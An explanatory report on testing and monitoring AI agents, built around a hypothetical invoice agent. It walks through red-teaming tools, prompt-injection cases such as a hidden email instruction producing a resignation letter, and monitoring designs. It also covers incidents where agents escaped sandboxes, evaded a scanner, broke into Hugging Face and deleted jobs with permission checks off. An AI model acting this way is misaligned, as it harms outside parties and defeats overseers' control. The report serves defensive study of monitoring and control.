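*AI Assurance* (2026) describes testing as a way to reduce risk, because no set of tests can prove that an AI system is correct. A short calculation gives the risk that remains after a clean result. Suppose an agent fails each test with probability *p*. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

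(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be about 1%.

Suppose the manufacturer receives one attack email each working day, or 250 a year. At a 1% failure rate, two or three would succeed each year, and at £18,000 each they would cost about £45,000. With 3,000 clean runs the bound falls to 0.1%, or about one success in four years. The risk tier can determine how far to go:

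| Tier | Actions | Clean runs required | Failure rate still possible | Cost at 10 cents a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Reading emails, entering invoices | 30 | About 10% | $3 |
| Middle | Answering suppliers | 300 | About 1% | $30 |
| High | Changing bank details, scheduling payments | 3,000 | About 0.1% | $300 |

Pan and Hou paid roughly ten cents per task with full AI review. At that price, running the whole set every working night would cost about $83,000 a year. Running it only after each change, assuming two changes a month, would cost about $8,000 a year, and a nightly sample of 60 runs would add $1,500. Using an attacking model that revises its emails would cost extra, as would the time spent examining failures.

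One failure in 300 runs raises the upper bound from 1% to about 1.6%. After a repair, the count starts again.

The value of the calculation depends on the choice of tests. If the manufacturer runs one poisoned invoice 300 times, it learns only about that invoice. If it runs 300 different attacks, it gets a bound on the average failure rate for that mixture, but the worst attack in the mixture may succeed more often than that. The bound also doesn't apply to kinds of attack that the testers never tried.

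Limits that software enforces need far fewer test runs. A program that refuses to change a bank account without a recorded telephone call behaves the same way each time, so a few dozen well-chosen cases can test it thoroughly. Three thousand runs against the model would give weaker assurance and cost more. The manufacturer should therefore put the limit in software first and spend its red-teaming budget on ways around it, such as fraud that begins with changing the telephone number.

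### What PyRIT covers

PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit, is Microsoft's open-source software for attacking AI models automatically. It sends prompts from a list or from an attacking model, continues the conversation over several turns if necessary, has another model score the replies, and stores the results. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, worked with OWASP's AI Exchange to test how well PyRIT works for red-teaming agents, and published the results in *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026).

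| Threat | PyRIT's coverage |
|---|---|
| Persuading the agent that it has a higher role | Yes, with prompts that the user writes |
| Planting false memories | Yes, but judged only by the model's replies |
| Shifting the agent's goal gradually | Yes |
| Misusing tools | Partial: it records what the model writes about a tool, but not the tool call |
| Drifting over a long task | Partial: it handles many turns but has no built-in way to detect drift |
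| Changes in the agent's internal state | No |
| Several agents acting together | No |

The gap in tool testing is the most serious one for the manufacturer. One of the alliance's test prompts is an instruction to transfer $100 to a particular account. If an agent scheduled the payment and then replied that it could not help, PyRIT on its own would record a refusal. The memory test has a similar weakness. Its prompts include a claim that an administrator authorised something earlier, but the test never puts a false entry in the agent's stored memory for it to find later.

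The alliance rates PyRIT's support for testing agents through prompts at 80% and for testing whole systems at 40%, without explaining how it calculated either figure. The list of covered and missing threats is more useful. The study targeted GPT-4, a model from 2023, so its results are weak evidence about current models.

An appendix gives results for 20 prompts on each of two threats. One attack succeeded in the memory test and none in the tool test. These figures may be illustrative, since the same appendix lists running the tests as a next step. Even if they are real, the true success rate in the tool test could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The alliance wants a rate below 5%, and showing that with the same confidence would take 59 attempts with no successes.

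PyRIT also takes work to set up. It has no official library of attack patterns, and many commercial models refuse to write attacks, so the user has to find a model that will. Connecting PyRIT to an agent usually requires custom code. Microsoft's *Task 02*, a workshop exercise, has students write the connection themselves because PyRIT has no convenient way to call an agent on Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building agents. The alliance concludes that PyRIT saves experts time but does not replace them.

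RAMPART, which Microsoft built on PyRIT, checks which tools the agent called and what changed as a result. So far its best-developed tests are for indirect prompt injection, the manufacturer's main concern. Microsoft has published the software but no figures on how many faults it finds.

### Microsoft's red-teaming agent in Foundry

Foundry also has a ready-made testing service, the AI Red Teaming Agent, which requires much less programming. The following details come from Microsoft itself (2025). The service tests whether an agent leaks sensitive data, takes prohibited actions, departs from its task, or obeys instructions hidden in emails and documents. It drafts a list of prohibited actions from a template, and a person has to confirm or edit the list before the tests start. The service then writes attacks to suit the agent's tools and examines both the agent's replies and the tool outputs.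 Companies can schedule the tests or run them with every code change.

The confirmation step is useful because only the company knows its own rules. For example, Microsoft's template allows financial transactions if a person approves them, but the manufacturer would need to add that a supplier's bank details count as part of a payment.

According to Microsoft's December 2025 documentation, the service was a preview that worked only with certain agents hosted on Foundry and with Azure tools, so a company that had built its own payment tool could not include it. Each test for data leakage or prohibited actions used a single message in English, so these tests would miss the telephone fraud and any attack in German. The simulated tools could supply fake data but could not imitate a tool's behaviour, and the service had no fully locked-down sandbox. Microsoft also warned of false positives and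 advised people to review the results before acting on them.

The service reports its attack success rate per attempt, not per scenario. A small scan can also look more reassuring than it is. In Microsoft's *Task 01*, another workshop exercise, students run 20 attacks, five in each of four categories, and confirm that all of them failed. If all five attacks in a category fail, the upper bound on that category's attack success rate is still 45%. A scan of this size is fine for an exercise but would be a poor basis for a release.

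Microsoft quotes a customer, the software company Blue Yonder, saying the service is helpful, but gives no detection rates. A scan that finds no faults is weak evidence that an agent is safe until someone plants known faults in an agent and counts how many the service finds.

### The Atlas response loop

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a fuller cycle of testing and repair. Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can click, type and read mail on the user's behalf. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a model to attack the agent. This approach was a forerunner of the one it later used for GPT-Red. In one of the model's attacks, an email in the user's inbox contained hidden instructions. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent followed those instructions and instead sent a resignation letter to the user's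 chief executive.

When the attacking model finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains the agent on the attacks that currently work, so that the next version learns to ignore them. It also studies how each attack unfolded to improve the monitoring, the model's safety instructions, and the software around the model. OpenAI can do the same with attacks it sees outsiders using. By December 2025, it had released a model trained this way to all Atlas users.

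OpenAI has some advantages over outside attackers, such as seeing the agent's full reasoning after each attempt. It reported finding attack strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming or in outside reports. But it did not publish success rates from before and after the update, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

The manufacturer can copy only part of this cycle, because it rents its model and cannot retrain it. It can add a successful attack to its tests, tighten the agent's permissions, give the monitor a new rule, and report the attack to the model's developer.

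### Testing the boundaries, and repairing the weakness

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI planned to move towards continuous red-teaming by agents. It would regularly use its own models to test its research systems, including the shared services and network settings that earlier tests had tended to examine one at a time. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that its wider security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", with many workloads paused until they met the new standard.

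The first improvements did not prevent another escape in September, which Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company then set its strongest models to attack the boundaries. According to DIGIT's *OpenAI Report Reveals How AI Models Escape Security Controls* (2026), these attacking agents used hundreds of billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, and found weaknesses in almost every remaining service with limited internet access. In response, OpenAI patched software and tightened its network restrictions.

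This is good evidence that intensive automated testing finds faults that earlier work missed, though it can't show that none remain. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, an exercise of that size would cost a company hundreds of thousands of dollars. The manufacturer doesn't need testing on that scale for an invoice agent, but it should expect its software suppliers to test the systems that many customers share.

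The July events also show that a team can fix the attack it has seen without fixing the underlying weakness. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over the package server. It rebuilt the server, removed the shared password and blocked the route they had used. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed on 6 July, and OpenAI resumed its security tests the next day. On 8 July, agents reached the internet through the same server by another route. A test that repeated the original attack would have kept passing after the rebuild. The underlying weakness was that untrusted agents shared a complex service that could connect to the outside. OpenAI later reconfigured its systems to remove such services where they might be vulnerable.

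Microsoft recommends checking each repair against variants of the original attack. If the manufacturer's agent obeys an instruction in white text in a PDF, an engineer could add a filter for white text, and the agent would then pass the test it had failed. Someone other than that engineer should then try the same instruction in the body of an email, in another language and in a scanned image, and hold back several versions for the final check. If any version works, another filter is unlikely to fix the problem, and the agent should not be allowed to edit bank details while it is reading suppliers' mail.

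## Observation: how companies monitor their own agents and what they see

Red-team tests cover only the situations testers thought of, so a company also has to monitor what its agents do in real work. The most detailed public accounts of this monitoring come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which monitor the coding agents their employees use. Those agents have far wider access than an invoice agent, but a smaller company can build its monitoring in much the same way.

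### From log to alert

A monitor can examine only what the company records. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) lists what OpenAI logs about Codex, its coding agent: employees' prompts, tool-call approvals and refusals, tool results, and the network connections that its software allowed or blocked. Conventional security logs record that a program started or a file changed, but not what the employee had asked for. If the manufacturer logs only that an account number changed at 10:14, nobody can tell whether the agent obeyed a hidden instruction, guessed, or confused two suppliers. The manufacturer also needs to record the email the agent read, any available reasoning, and the exact tool call.

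Having a strong model read all of this is expensive, so most pipelines have several stages. Cheap checks run on everything, stronger AI models examine what those checks flag, and people review the cases that remain. The manufacturer's first stage could be a rule that flags every change to bank details, plus a small classifier that detects instructions in incoming emails. A stronger model would then read the whole trajectory of each flagged run, and a clerk might get one or two cases a day.

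The first stage should flag too much, because later stages can discard its false alarms but can't catch what it misses. Anthropic reports that the first stage of Claude Code's classifier, a quick yes-or-no filter, wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by employees. In the second stage, the same model reasons step by step about the flagged calls, which cut false alarms to 0.4% of all calls. But the second stage also cleared some real dangers. In the test of 52 overeager actions, the share missed rose from 6.6% after the first stage to 17% after both.

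Even a false-alarm rate of 0.4% matters when real problems are rare. If one tool call in 1,000 is dangerous, then among 10,000 calls the classifier would catch about eight of the ten dangerous ones and raise 40 false alarms, so five out of six alarms would be false. Claude Code handles this by returning most blocked actions to the agent, which looks for a safer way. If every alarm goes to a person instead, that person may learn to dismiss them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case of this in a related process, where automated monitors flagged faulty training environments but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

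### Reviewing actions later, or holding them

*Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) describes Google's plan for choosing between offline and online monitoring. Google would review low-risk, reversible actions after a delay and repair any damage quickly, but block particularly dangerous actions before they take effect. The manufacturer could likewise check ledger entries in the evening and hold every change to bank details until it has been checked.

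The acceptable delay in reviewing an action depends on when the action becomes irreversible. In March 2026, OpenAI's monitor reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end. At the manufacturer, a monitor that fast could flag a payment scheduled at 3 p.m. in time for someone to remove it from the 4 p.m. batch, but not one scheduled at 3:45. The company could hold late payments until the next day, which would be cheaper than checking every payment instantly.

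Google measures its monitoring by coverage, recall (the share of misaligned behaviour that the monitor catches in the activity it covers) and time to response. Coverage and recall multiply, so a monitor that covers half of the agents' activity and catches 90% of the misbehaviour there catches 45% overall, if misbehaviour is equally common in the other half. Shah and Flynn give no values for Google's own system.

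A check on single actions can pass every step of a harmful sequence, as OpenAI's scanner did with the split token. A trajectory monitor can recognise the sequence, but some steps may take effect before the pattern is clear. The manufacturer needs both a rule that holds each change to bank details and a monitor that can pause a run when the agent keeps trying new ways to complete a rejected payment.

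The company also has to keep its logs long enough to detect patterns that extend over several sessions. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's document, reports that Anthropic is moving towards keeping customer data from its most capable models for 30 days. Anthropic had caught several attacks only by comparing many requests over time. The two-day telephone fraud against the manufacturer would fit within that 30-day period.

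### OpenAI in March, July and August 2026

OpenAI published its first detailed figures on monitoring its internal coding agents in March. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the monitor used GPT-5.4 Thinking to read whole conversations, including the chain of thought and tool outputs. It covered more than 99.9% of internal coding traffic and had reviewed tens of millions of trajectories over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for cases such as coherent scheming, where a model pursues a hidden plan.

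If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, the monitor raised at most one moderate alert per 20,000 trajectories. The rate of actual misbehaviour could be lower, because some alerts came from deliberate tests, or higher, because the monitor may have missed cases. The 0.1% of trajectories it did not cover could amount to 20,000 or more, mostly from bespoke or local setups, where other controls may be weaker too.

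The March monitor was useful. In one case, an agent that had been refused access tried several ways around the restriction before using a permitted approach. OpenAI found that its instructions to the agent had encouraged this, and rewording them made such incidents less frequent but did not stop them. The manufacturer might similarly discover that the instruction "clear all overdue invoices by Friday" leads its agent to guess account numbers.

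OpenAI also reported that the monitor had flagged every case that employees reported independently, and some that they had not reported. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because employees report only what they notice, and the published figures do not include the number of reports. If there were ten, a monitor that misses 26% of such cases would still have a 5% chance of catching all ten (0.74¹⁰).

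OpenAI's July account concerns the long-running model that had split a token to get past a scanner. Tests before deployment had not revealed such behaviour. In another run, the model was supposed to post its results only to the company's Slack, but after escaping its sandbox it posted them publicly on GitHub, as the benchmark's instructions required. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but several outsiders had already seen the method and went on to use it, which monitoring after the fact could not reverse.

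OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests and the trajectory monitor, and trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs. It then restored limited access and observed no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks. The first version of the monitor interrupted people too often, so OpenAI kept adjusting it.

OpenAI tested these safeguards by replaying past failures, but the test was small. The model also did not always repeat its misbehaviour, because its runs vary and OpenAI could not reconstruct the original conditions exactly. One of the actions the monitor missed was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop. OpenAI judged this action to be of low severity, but it did no damage only because it timed out, and the monitor would probably have missed it even if it had worked.

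In the monitoring system that OpenAI described in August, after the Hugging Face breach, the stage that uses the least computing power now inspects the model's internal activity instead of reading text. Small detectors called activation classifiers do this at every token the model generates. They pass possible problems to a series of automated investigators, each using more computing power than the last, which examine the tool calls, the available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to alert people within 30 minutes, and staff who cannot rule out a serious violation are expected to pause the activity.

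OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the work being monitored, though this varies a lot between workloads. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that OpenAI will not pass the cost on to customers and has not disclosed how much of its total compute it monitors, so the total compute used for monitoring remains unknown. OpenAI's August account also gives no figures for catches or false alarms, so nobody outside the company can judge what the extra compute achieves.

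The computing cost would be minor for the manufacturer. If its agent costs ten cents per invoice to run, 200 invoices cost $20 a day, and monitoring at the same proportion adds $4 a day, or about $1,000 a year. Staff time would cost more, because checking ten alerts a day at five minutes each would take a clerk about 200 hours a year. The company would therefore gain more from reducing false alarms than from finding a cheaper monitor.

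### Automatic reviewers in place of approval prompts

An online monitor can also take over the decisions that users would otherwise make through approval prompts. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains why OpenAI built one for Codex. Codex works inside a sandbox and had to ask the user before doing anything outside it. The constant prompts led some users to switch off the restrictions altogether. A sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff had let Codex run any command beginning with "python" without asking, which allows almost anything.

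With auto-review, a second agent decides on these requests, while the sandbox stays as strict as before. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that this reviewer typically reads the user's messages, the working agent's updates, the relevant tool calls and their outputs, and the proposed action. If it refuses, it gives a reason, and the working agent has to find a safer way or ask the user. Repeated refusals end the run.

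Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from internal use. Codex carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox and sent the other 720 to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so people were interrupted three times instead of 720.

A 99% approval rate shows that the reviewer rarely blocks agents, but not that it is safe. OpenAI tested safety on artificial cases, where the reviewer stopped 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate for prompt injections fell to 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering, although Trębacz and colleagues considered most of the additional misses too minor to block. Red-teamers also misled the reviewer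 into approving commands.

Auto-review never examines what the agent does inside the sandbox. This would matter at the manufacturer, where the agent uses the supplier register and the payment scheduler every day. If the company put all the agent's everyday tools inside the sandbox, the reviewer would never examine a fraudulent change of bank details. To have these changes reviewed, the company would have to keep all changes of bank details outside the sandbox, even though the agent makes about five a day.

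Anthropic shows the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Software removes the agent's explanations, which might persuade the classifier that a dangerous action is fine, and the tool outputs, which might contain an attacker's instructions. When Anthropic left both in, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. A separate probe scans incoming content for prompt injections and adds a warning for the agent if it finds any. The classifier also checks any task that one agent delegates to another, because the second agent would otherwise treat the first one's instruction as if it came from the user.

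However, the classifier cannot determine where the agent got a piece of information. A monitor like this at the manufacturer could not distinguish an account number in a supplier's letter from one the agent had made up. An ordinary program could check whether the number appears in any document from that supplier.

Anthropic's main results for auto mode come from its original account of the classifier and from Anthropic's update of August 2026:

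| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls by employees | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| 52 real overeager actions | 17% missed |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | 5.7% missed |
| 1,053 sessions with one dangerous command inserted | 11% missed |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after repairs | 7% missed |
| 720 attempts at prompt injection | None succeeded |

The highest miss rate in the table, nine out of 52, is for the only real misbehaviour. It is also the least certain, since with only 52 cases the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. Overeager actions are probably harder to judge than attacks because the judgement depends on what the user meant to allow. Sending passwords to a stranger is almost always wrong, but deleting a file may be what the user wanted.

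The inserted commands are the best evidence for auto mode, because the paid testers who saw the same commands stopped only 13.6% of them. The result from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, is also fairly convincing, because the company withheld a set of attacks from Anthropic. After Anthropic's repairs, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

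The injection result shows little about auto mode, because attacks in the same test succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Claude models running without it. The effect of a reviewer is easier to see in OpenAI's results. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with auto-review, which suggests the reviewer stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Anthropic commissioned this comparison from Trajectory Labs. It left out the safeguards built into both companies' browser products, and OpenAI had released a new version of auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

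Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose the mode themselves and may use auto mode for different work, so the classifier may not explain the whole difference.

Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test with a much less favourable result. In 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped, often because the agent made the change by editing project files, which auto mode allows without running the classifier. Ambiguous cases would raise any monitor's miss rate, so this does not refute Anthropic's 17%, but it shows how much the rate depends on the cases tested. Anthropic still recommends that people review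 high-stakes changes to live infrastructure, and the manufacturer should have people review changes to bank details too.

### Coverage at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic also monitors its employees' agents offline, and coverage varies enormously. These are the shares that its August 2026 risk report gives, according to ai.rud.is:

| Internal traffic | Share monitored |
|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning from common agent harnesses | All |
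| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% |
| Tool calls with significant effects from common coding harnesses | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A second stage filters out false positives and leaves about 50 trajectories a week for researchers to read. Anthropic acknowledges that the monitoring does not cover some agent use and that there are simple ways to disable it.

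Sampling is a reasonable way to estimate how common a behaviour is, but a poor way to catch a single event. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, one harmful action has a 1 in 500 chance of being checked. If an agent repeated the action 100 times, there would still be an 82% chance that none of them was checked (0.998¹⁰⁰). The manufacturer makes only about five changes to bank details a day, so it has no reason to check only a sample.

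In one incident at Anthropic, an employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Following old instructions, the agent started other agents with permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned of the agents from the missing jobs. It believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs but cannot confirm this because it has no record.

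In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the critic thezvi questions Anthropic's argument that its monitoring would reveal seriously misbehaving models. He points to 141,006 cases in which a model under evaluation had unintended internet access, which Anthropic noticed only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. On 31 August, Anthropic conceded that its security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

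Anthropic has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. For evaluations, it added a classifier that detects attempts to escape the test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This is a substantial improvement, but offline monitoring still doesn't cover all internal use, and agents set up in unusual ways are the most likely to be missed.

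Google's account has the fewest figures. Its prototype reviews coding agents' trajectories afterwards and passes suspicious ones to people. By June 2026 it had analysed a million tasks. Shah and Flynn report that most of the flagged events came from agents misunderstanding a request or being too eager to fulfil it, but they don't say how many events were flagged. Google used the results to build a live monitor for another agent, Gemini Spark. The monitor lets the company respond to problems such as accidental data deletion as they occur.

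In Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026), Flynn describes a more ambitious goal, a monitor that can detect when an agent departs from normal behaviour on any task and cut off its access. This is difficult for coding agents because their work differs every day. It should be much easier for an invoice agent, which repeats the same few steps 200 times a day.

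OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all report mainly overeager agents and no model pursuing a hidden plan. Their agreement is good evidence that overeagerness is the most common problem monitors can detect in coding agents, but weaker evidence that no model has a hidden plan, since such a model would try to avoid detection.

### Objections to AI monitors

In March, OpenAI was using GPT-5.4 to monitor agents from the same model family. Such a monitor could share the agents' blind spots or, worse, hide their misbehaviour. OpenAI's monitoring team accepts that this deserves attention but prefers to use its strongest models as monitors. It also runs other models, including older ones, over the same trajectories. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at recognising both risks and users' intentions. They also argue for separating the agent from the reviewer, because an agent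 under pressure to finish a task may treat an approval rule as an obstacle, whereas the reviewer has no task to finish.

These are sensible replies, but none of them measures how often two models miss the same case. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful runs. If their errors are independent, together they miss 1%, but if they miss the same runs, they still miss 10%. A company could measure this overlap by testing both monitors on the same set of known harmful runs. Anthropic uses older Claude models to monitor newer ones, so the monitor and the agent are different models from the same family.

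Another objection is that the chain of thought may stop being informative. OpenAI's own research, quoted by The Next Web, found that the method "can cause a model to hide its intent". The danger is greatest when developers reward a model for reasoning that looks good, because the model may then learn to write acceptable reasoning without behaving any better. OpenAI and Anthropic both try to avoid this, but each has done it by accident in some training runs. OpenAI found no clear loss of readability afterwards but could not rule out subtler effects. Monitors can also create this risk when they are used in training. When Anthropic put its new classifier into training environments, it had to modify the classifier so that models would not learn to evade it.

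The companies respond by relying on more than one kind of evidence. OpenAI's August system inspects the model's internal activity as well as its text. Claude Code's classifier ignores the reasoning, so it can still block a harmful action that follows an innocent explanation. Shah and Flynn expect Google to need to analyse behaviour, and perhaps the models' inner workings, as models become better at hiding their reasoning. The manufacturer rents its model and cannot inspect the internals, so it should base its most important checks on actions and treat the reasoning as supplementary evidence.

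Monitoring agents also means monitoring the people who use them. OpenAI's March system read complete conversations, including everything employees typed. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI says people see only the conversations that the monitor flags. This limits how much colleagues read, but the company still stores the rest, and stored logs tend to be used for other purposes. OpenAI also uses its Codex logs to study how staff adopt the tool. That use is fairly harmless, but the same records could show a manager how often each employee needs help. The manufacturer's logs would also contain suppliers' emails and bank details. The manufacturer should tell staff what it records, restrict who can search the logs, set a date for deleting them, and rule out using them to assess employees' performance.

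### Counting the missed cases

None of these accounts can show how much the monitors missed. OpenAI acknowledged in March that it could not yet confidently measure its miss rate on real traffic. A company can count its alerts and check which were false, but it has no list of the harmful runs that never triggered one. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's offline monitor found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions and clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002%. The true rates could be higher, because these figures cover only what the monitor found.

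The figures also depend on each company's definitions. OpenAI counts conversations by severity, Anthropic counts completions by type of behaviour, and Google gives only the most common cause, so nobody can use the figures to rank the companies. A company that monitors more of its traffic and searches more thoroughly will report more problems. The companies also choose what to publish, although both OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed embarrassing failures. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) acknowledges errors in the company's monitoring and describes its standard of rigour as insufficient for more capable future models. It also concedes that a model might behave well for months to avoid getting caught, in which case a clean record would not be enough to show that the model was safe.

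Reading a random sample of unflagged runs would help only if missed cases were fairly common. Suppose one in every 20,000 unflagged runs is harmful, which is about the rate of OpenAI's moderate alerts. People would have to read about 60,000 unflagged runs for a 95% chance of finding one. At the 50 a week that Anthropic's researchers review, this would take 23 years.

Planting known cases is much quicker. Over a few months, the manufacturer could add 60 bad runs to its logs, such as ones with guessed account numbers or forged letters, without telling the clerks who handle the alerts. If the monitor flagged all 60, its miss rate for cases like these would probably be below 5%. The company would also learn whether the clerks dismissed any of the alerts. The result covers only the kinds of case that were planted, so someone would have to keep inventing new ones.

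## Incident reports: what was detected, and when people stepped in

Planted cases can measure how often a monitor raises an alert, but real incidents also show how people respond. In the best-documented case of 2026, a team at OpenAI saw signs of trouble almost eight weeks before anyone stopped the agents.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The breach of Hugging Face began during ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. Agents used the sandbox's package server to reach the internet and leave each other messages, and some then broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

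| Date | What the agents did | Who noticed | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left messages on the server and reached the internet | An internal team | The leaders who handled the July incident did not learn what it meant |
| 27 June | Scanned the research network, a day after gaining administrator rights on the server | A security tool, which alerted staff | Traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
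| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Monitoring systems and staff restoring the server | Opened a security incident and took the server offline |
| 6–7 July | Tried and failed to get out through the rebuilt server | Nobody, as far as OpenAI reports | Restarted the security tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | Nobody at OpenAI until 19 July | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which announced an intrusion on 16 July | On 17 July OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
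| 19 July | Used credentials on the server in unusual ways | A security tool, at 12:03 UTC | Began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | | OpenAI's investigators | Connected the activity to the breach and told Hugging Face |

The summary dates the server rebuild to 8 July, but the technical report's log shows the new server running early on 6 July, which fits with the tests restarting the next day.

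The alert of 27 June worked as intended, and staff found that agents were using the server as a message board. OpenAI does not explain why staff let the run continue, but a likely reason is that they expected a hacking test to set off security alarms. However, the agents were scanning OpenAI's research network, which was outside the test. A rule to stop any run that left its assigned target would not have depended on how alarming the on-call staff found the activity.

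Staff quickly took the server offline on 5 July, revoked the agents' credentials, and by 6 July had reported the flaw to the software's maker. But they treated the incident mainly as a compromised server. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or how significant the agents' communication was, although one team had seen the board in May and another had found it in June. Agents were back on the internet at 12:06 a.m. on 8 July.

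The same thing could easily happen at the manufacturer. A clerk notices in May that the agent has opened records it did not need. In June the IT department sees a strange login, and in July the finance department corrects a wrong account number. Each fixes their own problem, and nobody realises that all three involve the same agent.

After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI took five hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping the runs. In that time agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool, and created a new administrator account. One agent completed its assigned exercise three minutes before the halt began. If the manufacturer got an alert at 10:30 a.m. and took as long to respond, it would act at 4:04 p.m., four minutes after the day's payments went out.

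Stopping everything took even longer. A company can be sure it has stopped its agents only if it knows where they are all running. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of models behind most of the breach, but it found and shut down another version on 29 July.

The test results also contained an earlier warning. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The longer the agents worked, the more likely they were to try something outside the rules. Repeated failure at a task is therefore a sensible point for a person to step in. For example, if a bank rejects a payment to a supplier three times, the manufacturer's agent should hand the invoice to a clerk.

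### Would OpenAI's later monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI says the monitoring it introduced afterwards would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents had been on the internet for about three days before they first extracted data from Hugging Face on 11 July, and their reasoning contained plenty for a monitor to flag. Some wrote openly that they were attacking an outside company without permission, while others called the activity unethical and refused to join in.

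However, OpenAI made this claim with hindsight, and acknowledges that it used what it learned from the investigation to improve the monitor's recall on this kind of behaviour. A monitor will usually do well on the case its developers have been studying. A better test would be to freeze the monitor's settings and then try it on incidents its developers had not seen. OpenAI also doesn't report how many other alerts the monitor would have raised that week. If the monitor had paged staff about dozens of harmless hacking exercises, they might have dismissed this alert too.

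OpenAI's existing AI monitors did not cover these evaluations, but people still received warnings in May and June. An earlier alert would therefore have prevented the breach only if the person receiving it had stopped the run. OpenAI has since adopted stricter rules on when staff must stop a run.

### The September pause

OpenAI reacted more strongly to the next escape, in which a research model gained limited internet access in September. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*. When frontier training resumed, it no longer had live internet access.

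In June, OpenAI let a single evaluation continue after agents scanned its network. Three months later, it paused its most important work for 11 days after an escape that involved only limited internet access. This is good evidence that the company had become more willing to stop, but pausing after an escape doesn't show that its monitors would catch the next one before it did any damage. A smaller business could accept such a long pause more easily if its staff could do the work manually. The manufacturer's clerks, for example, could probably handle 200 invoices a day for a week or two if they still knew how.

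### Anthropic's search of old transcripts

Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 stored evaluation runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude could have reached the internet in these runs, and in six of them, across three incidents, it had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

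Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the first day of the search, found the three incidents the next day, and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The response was fast, but the earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had not known that a misconfiguration had left the test machines online, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything either.

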